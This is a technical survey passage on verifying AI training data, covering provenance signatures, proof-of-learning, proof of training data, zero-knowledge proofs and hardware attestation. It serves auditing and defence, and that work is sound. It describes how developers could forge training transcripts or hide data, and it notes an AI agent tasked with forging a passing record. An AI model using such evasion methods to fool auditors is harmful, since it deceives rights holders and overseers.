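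Signed provenance records follow the data from step to step. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Everyone who handles the data signs a hash of what they received and a hash of what they passed on. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose a system in which every change to the data produces such a record, which a trusted service stores. They tested a prototype by fine-tuning two small models. They recognise that the company producing a dataset may omit or misdescribe its inputs, and they use secure hardware to make tampering harder.

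For the flood article, the publisher would sign the web page, the crawler's operator would sign what it downloaded, the company that cleaned the text would sign its version, and the developer would sign the final training set. If the developer crawled and cleaned the data itself, it signs everything after the first step. The records then show little more than that the developer hasn't changed its account since the date of the log. A signature from the publisher or a seller of licensed data is stronger evidence because it comes from someone with different interests.

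The main existing standard, C2PA, attaches signed records of origin to photographs and other media, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the idea to training datasets and models. But editing a file breaks the link to its original signature. Editing software can sign the new version, though the verifier then has to trust the software.

In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) set out what it would take to verify the whole chain from raw data through training to the model's answers and the later removal of data. At each stage, the company would check the previous stage's commitment, do its work, commit to the result and prove that it had done all this correctly. They found no system that covered the whole chain.

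One gap lies between the raw data and the training data, where a developer selects documents and converts them into a form the training program can use. A publisher that holds a web page cannot match it to a Merkle tree leaf containing cleaned tokens unless someone proves that the tokens were made from that page.

By 2026, companies had begun to use signatures, mainly for finished models. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but checking the signatures at download is still a manual step, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). A rights holder can use such a signature to confirm that the file comes from NVIDIA unaltered, but cannot learn anything about the training data from it.

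The link between the committed dataset and the model people run can also break after release, because many people run copies that third parties have compressed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of such copies and found none that recorded everything an outsider needs to recreate the copy and compare the two.

For training data, there are mostly proposals. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system for signing datasets as well as models. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) drafts an internet standard for a signed chain from training data to a model's outputs, but it is an individual submission with an expiry date of 2 October 2026. *DCS* (2026) points out that some developers could not supply the first link in such a chain for their existing models, because they have not kept a complete record of their data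 sources.

### From the dataset to the weights

Suppose that in January a developer commits to a corpus that excludes the publisher's 10,000 articles and enters the root in a public log. In February, it trains its model on that corpus plus the articles. Every absence proof will still be valid and the date will be correct. The commitment shows only that the corpus existed in January, not that the developer trained the model on it or used no other data.

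Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, extends the tree to include the initial weights, the training settings, and the order in which the program used the data. The root then fixes a complete recipe for the model. To check that the recipe produces the model, the verifier has to repeat the training, or repeat a sample of it and accept some risk of missing a false entry. Alternatively, the verifier can rely on a zero-knowledge proof of the training or a statement signed by a secure chip.

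Even without that link, a commitment makes lying harder. A dishonest developer has to decide which documents to leave out before it knows which ones anyone will ask about. If the developer proves that an article is absent from the committed corpus and the model later reproduces several hundred words of it, the developer has to explain how the model learned them. An expert can then search the corpus for a near-copy, which the developer can no longer delete unnoticed.

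## Checking a training record by repeating parts of the run

To check whether a committed recipe really produced a model, a verifier can repeat part of the training. The developer keeps a training transcript, with the data order, settings, random seeds and checkpoints, and commits to it. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. It picks some segments of the run at random. A segment is the stretch from one checkpoint to the next.
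2. It obtains both checkpoints and the data for each chosen segment, and checks them against the commitment.
3. It starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps, and compares the resulting weights with the second checkpoint.

If the weights match, the declared data explains how the model changed over that segment. Berghoff, who described such a scheme at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, notes that the developer has to reveal only the data for the chosen segments.

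Berghoff also found that a developer can hide training data by understating the number of steps in a segment. For example, it could record 1,000 steps when it ran 5,000 and used the hidden data for the other 4,000. The record looks normal until someone repeats that segment. In Berghoff's example, the developer falsifies five of a run's 2,500 segments, the verifier repeats 50, and the developer escapes detection about 90 percent of the time.

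### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of this method for disputes over who trained a model. It relies on the owner having a record of the training run, which someone who stole the finished weights would not have. The record contains checkpoints, a list of the data items used in each step, hashes of those items, and the training settings. The verifier repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, because honest training tends to change them gradually and a forger's shortcuts are likely to produce large jumps.

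An owner with secret data can publish only the hashes and hand over the items when a verifier asks for them. The amount of protection depends on the number of passes through the data. If the run has only one pass, as is common for language models, a verifier that repeats 1 percent of every pass sees 1 percent of the data. If an image model is trained for 100 passes, each in a different order, the same verifier sees about 63 percent.

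Jia and colleagues wanted forging a log to cost at least as much as training the model. That would deter a thief, who is trying to avoid the cost of training, but not a developer with something to hide. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that such a developer knows the true transcript and might pay for a second training run to construct a false one.

### Why two honest runs differ

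Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the result rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

GPUs, the chips developers usually use to train models, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU split them differently, so their results can differ slightly, and these differences grow because every training step builds on the previous one. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) ran the same training on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software and random seed. The weights diverged across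 the three types, although repeated runs on one type gave identical results.

A verifier with different chips therefore has to accept some difference between its result and the recorded one. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance should be larger than the error in an honest repetition but much smaller than the distance between two complete runs with different random choices.

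Srivastava and colleagues found a way to remove the difference between the two chips' results. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model, which usually erases the difference. Rounding fails to do so when the two chips' values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 0.4999 and 0.5001 do when rounded to whole numbers. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

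With this method, every pair of the three GPU types produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per step on average, but the trainer can't predict which ones the auditor will need, so it has to log far more. For GPT-2, the log came to about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, the log for the 8.8 billion tokens in Choi and colleagues' experiment would be about 350 terabytes, while the model itself fits in half a gigabyte.

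Disputes are easier to settle when repeating a run produces identical weights. The auditor must first repeat the entire run. The trainer and the auditor then each put hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree and search for the first checkpoint that differs, halving the range each time. For 18,000 checkpoints, this takes about 15 comparisons. A judge then has to examine only one short stretch of training.

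### How forgers use the tolerance

A tolerance helps forgers as well as honest developers. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that many different checkpoints can pass because the verifier reduces a comparison of millions of weights to a single distance. Kong and colleagues relied on this to build logs that left out a disputed image.

Suppose the tolerance is 1 unit and a forger invents checkpoints 0.3 units apart. When the verifier repeats a segment, the declared data moves the weights 0.5 units in an unrelated direction. The resulting weights are at most 0.8 units from the next forged checkpoint, so the segment passes even though that data did not produce the checkpoint.

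Forgers can also manipulate the starting weights and the data. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented attacks of both kinds. In one, the forger chooses starting weights that pass a statistical test for randomness but are close to the finished model. In the other, the forger adds slight noise to training items so that a genuine training step on them moves the weights towards the finished model. An attack from other research achieves a similar effect by reordering real items.

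*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a proof of learning that works at scale and withstands deliberate attacks as an unsolved problem.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. The verifier should, with high probability, accept a true transcript and reject any transcript that names a different dataset, even if the developer has far more computing power than the original training used. This requires that nobody can find a second dataset that would lead to the same weights through honest training, and that the verifier can detect invented checkpoints.

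To meet the first requirement, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's control over the starting weights and the data order. The developer hashes every document and computes a random seed from the hashes:

s = H( H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r )

Here r is a short number that the developer may choose, to allow several experiments on the same data. A public procedure turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Any change to a document changes both completely. To craft a document that pushes the weights in a certain direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when the model reaches it. But those weights depend on the seed, which the forger can compute only once the document is finished.

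To detect invented checkpoints, the researchers use the fact that a language model briefly fits the text it has just seen better than other text. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss of W on unused texts − loss of W on d

This memorisation score jumps at the checkpoint right after the model has trained on a document, then slowly declines. The verifier computes it for a sample of the documents in each segment. If the transcript is true, each document's largest jump should usually come in the segment where the transcript lists it. In experiments, this pattern appeared in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less.

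Researchers tested the method on several kinds of false transcript. In one, they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, which would let a developer hide the data the second run used early on. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints had not memorised the documents from before it. In another, they filled the gap with evenly spaced made-up checkpoints, which removed the jump, but those checkpoints had not memorised the documents in their own segments.

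The verifier can use the same scores to detect whether a developer skipped documents it claims to have used. It first finds a threshold such that the jumps of, say, 10 percent of unused texts fall below it. Suppose that only 1 percent of documents fall below this threshold when the model has trained on them. If the developer skipped half of a segment, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 percent of the segment's documents would fall below the threshold. Dividing this by 10 percent gives 0.55, an upper limit on the share of the segment that was skipped. In the experiments, the test could distinguish a segment missing 5 percent of its data from an intact one.

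These scores take little compute because the verifier only has to run the model, which uses about a third as much compute as training on the same text. The tests calculate the loss four times on every hundredth document, so they use 4 × 0.01 / 3, or about 1.3 percent, of the original training compute. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating a suspicious one adds another 5.6 percent.

For these repetitions, Choi and colleagues use a measure from later work on proof of learning:

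error = distance from rerun to recorded checkpoint / average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint

This prevents cheating by spacing checkpoints closely. In the example with a tolerance of 1 unit, the error could be as large as 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, whereas in an honest repetition it should be close to zero.

### Additions that slip through

To test whether they could detect hidden additions, Choi and colleagues added text to one segment, either 50 percent more as ordinary web text or 5 percent more as computer code. The memorisation scores looked normal, but the weights had changed more than usual over that segment, and repeating the training for that segment revealed the addition.

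A publisher's articles could easily be a smaller addition than any the researchers tried. A segment in this experiment contains about 490 million tokens, so 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each would add only 2 percent to one segment. A single article would add about one part in 490,000, and its effect would probably be too small to distinguish from hardware noise.

A developer could also hide a jump in the weights by temporarily lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, or could make small direct edits to the weights. The researchers don't claim to detect either. Their method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so nobody can hash that data in advance.

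### A computer that both sides trust

Choi and colleagues' verifier sees the data, the code and the weights, which a developer is unlikely to show a rival or a foreign government. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, suggests having the trust run the checks in secret or hiring verifiers legally bound to secrecy. Shavit's proposal is for parties that wouldn't accept a promise of secrecy.

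The developer and the verifier would set up a cluster of chips that both trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. At first the developer gives the verifier only hashes of its data, settings and checkpoints, and perhaps the distances between checkpoints. The verifier then picks the segments to check, and the developer loads the files into the cluster. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the segments and reports only whether the transcript passed.

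The same cluster can run other programs on the verified transcript, such as one that searches the data for a publisher's articles. The developer would want to approve these programs, because enough yes-or-no answers could reveal much of the corpus.

The verifier needs to know that the cluster computes correctly, and the developer needs to know that it leaks nothing. A neutral party could run it, or the two sides could guard it together. Shavit expects that they might need a separate cluster for each type of training chip, and notes that a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

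A cluster can check only the transcripts it receives. To find hidden runs, Shavit proposes that chips save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a valid transcript for every hash the inspectors find. This requires a register of who owns which chips and reliable logging software on the chips, so it is more realistic for an international agreement than for a copyright case.

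### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses*, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, moves most of the checking to the developer's own machines. A small program runs alongside the training and does the following for each step:

1. It records a hash of the batch, plus short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to calculate each update.
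2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It derives a random number from these entries, the previous record and a one-time value. In 1 percent of cases, the number tells the program to repeat the step and compare the results.
4. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it replaces after every step.

The trainer can't cheat only on steps that won't be checked, because the program draws the random number only after recording the results. It also can't alter or delete an old record without breaking the chain of hashes. An outside verifier reads the chain from start to finish and checks that each step starts from the weights the previous step ended with. It doesn't have to repeat any training itself. Hardware noise matters much less because the program repeats a step on the machine that first ran it. In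 a small test, repeating training on the same hardware gave exactly the same result, bit for bit.

The program saves a sketch of the weights at every step, because saving all of them would be far too slow. To make the sketch, it multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed set of random vectors, which produces a few weighted sums for each row, and hashes the sums. If there are 20 sums per row, any change to 20 or fewer weights in a row changes at least one sum. To alter a row without changing the sketch, an attacker therefore has to change at least 21 of its weights in a precise pattern. Anyone who has the finished model can compute its sketch and check that it matches the record.

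Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the system, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures are for a model split across two GPUs, where the system can do much of its copying while the GPUs wait for each other. When 1 percent of the training steps were repeated, the system almost always detected added, removed or substituted text in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model.

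What the record can certify depends on what the developer discloses. Liu and Sharma distinguish three settings:

| Setting | The developer discloses | The record can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Open training | Training and evaluation data, procedure, settings, weights | Which data the model trained on, and that the evaluation data was not part of it |
| Open weights | Evaluation data, architecture, weights | That the evaluation data was not part of the training data |
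| API | Only the ability to query the model | Nothing |

Evaluation data here means test questions, but a publisher could look up its articles in the same way. Most leading commercial models belong in the last row. Their developers would have to show the weights to someone the publisher trusts, perhaps inside a cluster like Shavit's.

### What a 1 percent check catches

If the program repeats each step with probability p, and k steps are false, the chance of catching at least one of them is

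1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1 percent, this gives:

| False steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 21 | 19% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The publisher's 10,000 articles contain 10 million tokens, which would fit into 21 batches of the size Choi and colleagues used. A developer that put them all into 21 steps would have an 81 percent chance of escaping detection. If it spread them over thousands of steps, the program would almost certainly catch it. Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly in their experiments, which makes detection more likely. For one article in one batch, the chance of detection equals p, so a verifier would need 95 percent of the steps repeated to be 95 percent sure of catching it.

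The developer must also have only one attempt. With 100 false steps, it escapes detection 37 percent of the time, so if it could secretly discard failed runs, it would need fewer than three runs on average to pass. Liu and Sharma therefore require the developer to register each run in advance, and they count an abandoned run as a failure.

The formula assumes that repeating a false step always exposes it. That is reasonable if the developer trained on hidden text, because doing so changes the optimizer state and nearly all the weights. The mathematical guarantee for the worst case is much weaker. Suppose an attacker changes only 21 of 2 billion weights, in a pattern that the sketch doesn't detect, and leaves the optimizer state alone. The program also compares one randomly chosen weight when it repeats the step, but it will pick one of the 21 only about once in 100 million times. Liu and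 Sharma tried to train a model with 100 million weights to behave differently without changing its sketch, and the sketch detected every attempt they report.

### What the developer's machine could hide

The practical version of the system depends on the disguised signing program, which runs on a computer that the suspected party controls. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours, but the researchers acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. Part of the system also shares its working environment with the developer's code, and they describe their protection there as "best-effort". The formal version replaces the disguised program with a cryptographic proof, which would be much slower.

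A developer could also hide text in the training code, which the batch hashes would not cover. The system therefore records the size of the code for a training step, since a large archive would make the code conspicuously long.

The starting weights are harder to deal with. A developer could train a model on the publisher's articles, then start a new, fully recorded run from that model. The record of the new run would be accurate but would not include the articles. Liu and Sharma allow any starting weights so that their system also works for fine-tuning, and they assume that the verifier can inspect them for hidden information. That assumption is unsafe for billions of numbers that may have come from an earlier training run. For a model trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues' seed would solve the problem, because the verifier could use it to recompute the starting weights. For a fine-tuned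 model, Jia and colleagues would also require a proof for the original model and for any earlier model it was based on.

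## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier that repeats part of a training run has to see the data and the weights, or trust a computer that does. A zero-knowledge proof of training is meant to remove both conditions. The developer computes the proof from its secret records, and anyone can check it without the data, the weights or a second training run. The statement it proves has this form:

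*The developer knows a dataset D and weights W such that D matches the published commitment to the data, W matches the published commitment to the model, and running training algorithm A on D gives W.*

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a system has to guarantee. An honest developer can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. A dishonest developer with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the hidden values. In most systems, the verifier does learn the model's architecture and the number of training steps, because they are part of A.

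The proof is useful to the publisher because it shows that D includes all the training data. If A computes W from D and nothing else, no other text can have influenced the weights, not even one article in a single batch. The developer could then show that the flood article is absent from the committed dataset, which would establish the exclusion claim at least for that exact string of characters.

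As with a training record, the starting weights must still come from a public random seed. The proof also doesn't show how the developer obtained the data. Someone must also check that customers are using the committed model, which for an API requires another kind of proof, that a given answer came from the committed weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of the resources that proofs require, reports that this takes 803 seconds for a prompt of 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights. The survey also includes a newer figure from the vendor Attestable of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights.

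### One training step as equations

These proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime and can directly check only additions and multiplications. The developer therefore has to express the whole training step as equations that use only those two operations.

Take a model with a single weight, 1.37, which predicts a value by multiplying its input by the weight. The training example has input 2.15 and correct answer 2.50, and the learning rate is 0.10. To get whole numbers, the developer stores everything in hundredths, so the weight becomes 137. A product of two such numbers is 100 times too large, so the developer divides by 100 and keeps the remainder:

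- Prediction: 137 × 215 = 100 × 294 + 55
- Error: 294 − 250 = 44
- Gradient (error times input): 44 × 215 = 100 × 94 + 60
- Size of the update: 10 × 94 = 100 × 9 + 40
- New weight: 137 − 9 = 128

The proof shows that some hidden numbers satisfy all five equations and match the commitments. The 137 must match the old weights, the 215 and 250 must match an item in the committed dataset, and the 128 must match the new weights, which the next step starts from.

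The developer must also prove that every remainder lies between 0 and 99, for instance by showing that it occurs in a public table of those hundred numbers. Otherwise, the developer could write 137 × 215 = 100 × 200 + 9,455, which is also correct, and claim a prediction of 2.00. The three multiplications in this small example require three of these extra checks.

A real model multiplies large matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum. To check such sums without adding them up, most systems for large models use a method called sumcheck. Suppose the developer claims that a billion hidden numbers add up to S:

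1. The developer splits the numbers into two halves and reports the total of each, A and B. The verifier checks that A + B = S.
2. The verifier picks a random number v. The developer merges the halves into one list of half the length, replacing each pair a and b with (1 − v) × a + v × b. The total of the new list should be (1 − v) × A + v × B.
3. They repeat this with the new list. After 30 rounds a single number is left, and the verifier checks it against the commitment.

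If S is false, at least one of the reported totals is also false. The merged total can then be correct for at most one value of v, and v has about 2²⁵⁵ possible values in Liang and colleagues' system. For sums of products, as in a matrix multiplication, the developer sends a short polynomial in each round instead of two totals. It also adds random masks so that the totals reveal nothing.

### Why rounding and nonlinear functions are expensive

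With sumcheck, a developer can prove matrix multiplication, the bulk of ordinary training, with relatively little computation. The steps between multiplications are harder to prove because language models use exponentials, square roots and other functions that no short list of additions and multiplications reproduces exactly. The usual solution is a public table of every permitted input and its output, which has 65,536 rows for 16-bit numbers. The developer proves that each pair it used is in the table. In Liang and colleagues' measurements, softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into proportions, took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights.

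Rounding causes a deeper problem. GPUs calculate with floating-point numbers, whose precision depends on their size. The equations above use fixed-point numbers, and without rounding the new weight would have been about 1.274 instead of 1.28. So the proof describes a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, and the results diverge over many steps. The developer can train with the proof's arithmetic from the start, or the verifier can allow a tolerance, which a forger could exploit.

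The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

### What full proofs have cost

Sanjam Garg and colleagues built one of the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that makes yes-or-no predictions. Haochen Sun and Hongyang Zhang's zkDL extended proofs of training to neural networks. Kaizen (2024) proved training steps of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. VeriLoRA (2026) proved fine-tuning of large language models, but only with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

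| System | Model | Weights | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | about 1,000 | 10 minutes for the whole training, plus about an hour for the commitments |
| zkDL | Neural network | 10 million | Under a second per batch |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, LoRA only | 13 billion | 249 seconds per step |

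These systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the table isn't a ranking. The VeriLoRA figure is for one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, with 80 gigabytes of memory. Xia and colleagues estimate that the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step. Checking a proof is fast by comparison, taking 130 milliseconds for Kaizen.

At Kaizen's speed, a million training steps would take 882 million seconds, or about 28 years. A developer that had saved the weights after every step could perhaps prove different steps on a thousand machines at once and finish in ten days, but it would still pay for 28 years of machine time. This estimate is for VGG-11, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many weights.

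Proving a thousand steps of fine-tuning at VeriLoRA's speed would take just under three days on one GPU, which a company might accept if a court or a large customer insisted. The proof would cover only the fine-tuning data, so it would be of no use if the publisher's articles went into pre-training.

### Proving less

Since a full proof is so expensive, several systems prove something narrower.

A protocol for verifiable fine-tuning, published in October 2025, adds rules about the data to the proof of fine-tuning. The developer commits to the dataset and a list of rules, for example that medical texts may make up at most 5 percent of the examples in each pass. Each item has a category label. The developer proves for every step that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared procedure, and proves for every pass that the count in each category stayed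 within the limit. The verifier doesn't have to learn which items were in which batch.

Xia and colleagues report a time of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but they do not report the model's size, so the figure is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's. The rules also apply only to the data's labels, so the proof still goes through if the developer labels a patient record "general".

Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) designed a system that lets a developer answer auditors' questions as they arise. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves once that the weights came from training on the data. When an auditor asks, for example, whether the dataset contains a close match for a certain photograph, the developer runs an agreed program on the hidden data and publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly. This is close to what a rights holder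 needs, and the program can look for near-copies, which an ordinary absence proof can't. The initial proof of training is still necessary, because without it the answers would be true of the committed dataset but perhaps not of the data the developer used. That proof took 328 seconds per step for MobileNet v2, an image model with 3.5 million weights.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to do without a proof of each step. Their example is a hospital that authorises a company to fine-tune a medical model on its records. They say that their system gives "statistical guarantees" that the company really did train the model on the records it names. It works as follows:

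1. The hospital signs a description of the dataset, including the root of its Merkle tree.
2. The company fine-tunes the model and computes the difference ΔW between the new and the old weights in each layer.
3. It derives a pseudorandom list of numbers v from the secret values behind its commitments to the description and the signature. It multiplies each entry of ΔW by the matching entry of v and adds up the products, which gives a binding value B.
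4. It proves that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, and that it calculated v and B correctly. It also proves that a hash ties the dataset's description to the user's question and the model's answer.

None of these equations connects ΔW with the contents of the dataset. If the company ignored the hospital's records and fine-tuned on stolen ones, it would still have the hospital's signature and could still subtract the old weights from the new and calculate B, so every check would pass. The checks would pass even if the company did no fine-tuning, in which case ΔW and B would be zero. The hash doesn't help either, because nobody proves that the committed model produced the answer.

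Namazi and colleagues prove that ZKPROV is secure against a different kind of cheating. They formally define a forgery as a proof that contains a signature on a description the hospital never signed. Preventing this shows that the company holds a valid authorisation, but not that the model learned from the authorised records. ZKPROV takes only 1.45 seconds for a model with 32 layers on a MacBook Air because it doesn't prove each training step. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining it with a proof of training such as Kaizen, which could support the claim that the model learned from those records but would add back the computation needed to prove every step.

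Liang and colleagues leave out the training data and prove how well a hidden model predicts a text. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then runs the model on the text and proves the resulting loss. Liang and colleagues report proving times for a 512-token passage on an A100 of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial numbers, not the time for a complete proof about a real model.

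This gives the publisher a reliable loss from a model that it can otherwise reach only through an API, but it doesn't directly prove anything about which data the developer used. Liang and colleagues mention using a low loss on one text as a sign that the text was in the training data, but having the exact loss doesn't reduce that test's high error rates.

The method would be more useful with a planted marker. After the developer has committed to its weights, the publisher could submit its real marker with 999 unused alternatives, without revealing which is real. If the publisher accuses the developer only when the real marker has the lowest loss, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a thousand. At 131 seconds each, the thousand proofs would take about a day and a half on one GPU.

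### Proving a random sample of a very large run

In 2025, zero-knowledge proofs of training looked impractical for the largest models. Mauricio Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that they would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, raising the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this increase comes from how earlier systems work, not from a basic limit. They propose a design that would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and expect a usable proof of concept within about 36 months.

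Most of the saving comes from proving only samples of the computation. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a secret description of the training procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. A device on the cables between the machines independently hashes the traffic, because the developer could otherwise invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.

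The auditor then picks a step, a part of the model and some random entries. The developer repeats that part of the calculation on its own GPUs and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the earlier hashes. If 1 percent of the entries in a matrix are wrong, a random sample of 4,605 will miss all of them with a probability of

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

The proof also follows the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, which removes the rounding problem. It splits each number into sign, exponent and digits and checks the rounding rule with whole-number equations, using about 90 for every multiplication and addition. Checking that many equations is practical only for a sample. The method also requires the GPUs to produce exactly the same bits when they repeat a step, which slows down training.

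That slowdown is the main part of the overhead, and it is the part that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured. Most of their other figures are estimates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' results repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% more training time | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 GPUs |
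| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program; a simpler version adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Proof of one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Estimate |
| All proofs for a run of 100,000 steps | About $326,000 | Estimate, with only ten steps proved completely |
| Usable proof of concept | 36 months | Estimate |

The measured slowdown grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6 percent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 percent at 8,192, so longer texts could push it above the stated range. These figures also apply to only one way of dividing a model among GPUs. The researchers would need new communication software to keep the overhead low for another common method, which splits each layer across the GPUs in a machine.

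A larger uncertainty is whether the central proof can be built. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates the gradients, for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this proof their riskiest milestone, and their first target is a model with a million weights. If the proof can't be built, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also have no settled way to match the traffic on the cables to the values the developer hashed.

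The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each token through a few specialised parts. It also excludes reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. The device on the cables can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these as future extensions.

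The main purpose of zero-knowledge proofs of training is to enforce limits on computing power, and a sample works well for that. The developer commits to a maximum before training, and each step's proof adds to a running total that must stay below it. A developer could also commit to a limit on the share of documents that a public classifier flags as dangerous, and prove compliance using a random sample of the dataset.

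Hidden training data is easy to catch in bulk. The auditor opens random positions in the batches and checks that each one holds an item from the committed dataset. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, then Q such checks expose it with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

If a developer used twice the data it declared, seven checks give a 99 percent chance of detection. If it used 10 percent more than it declared, 49 checks are enough for the same chance. Adding the publisher's 10,000 articles to a corpus of a billion documents makes α equal to 1.00001, and the auditor would need about 460,000 checks. For a single added article, the auditor would need 4.6 billion checks, which is more than the number of documents in the corpus.

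## Attestation by secure hardware and by trusted auditors

A developer needs far less computation to show how it trained a model if the verifier will trust a chip maker, or a person who inspects the data in confidence, instead of requiring a zero-knowledge proof.

### How a chip signs a statement

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system and the administrator don't have. Older versions protect a single program, while newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. The protected area can also include some NVIDIA GPUs.

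Remote attestation is a signed statement from the chip about what ran in the protected area. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe a system that uses it for language models. For a training run, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer loads the training program into the protected area. Before the program starts, the chip computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
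2. Whoever requests the statement sends a random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old statement.
3. The program checks that the GPU is genuine and in protected mode, reads the data and trains the model. It hashes the data, the settings and the finished weights.
4. The hardware signs all these hashes and the random number with a key that is supposed never to leave it.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the chip maker's help and compares the program's hash with that of a program it has approved.

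The verifier then knows that a certain program turned a dataset with hash D into a model with hash W. If the program reads no other data and creates the starting weights itself, D covers everything the model learned from, so including even one hidden article would change D.

The data itself needs some care, because a large corpus doesn't fit into protected memory. If the program hashed the whole corpus first and read it from an ordinary disk later, the developer could swap files in between. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so the researchers multiply the hashes together, which gives the same result in any order:

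M = h(d1, 1) × h(d2, 2) × … × h(dn, n), modulo a large prime

If three hashes are 7, 20 and 33, their product leaves a remainder of 75 when divided by the prime 101, whatever the order of multiplication. Each hash also covers the record's position in the file, so the developer can't answer a request for record 512 with record 90. A protected program can link M to a hash that the developer published earlier by reading the dataset once and signing both values.

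### Attesting a property of the data

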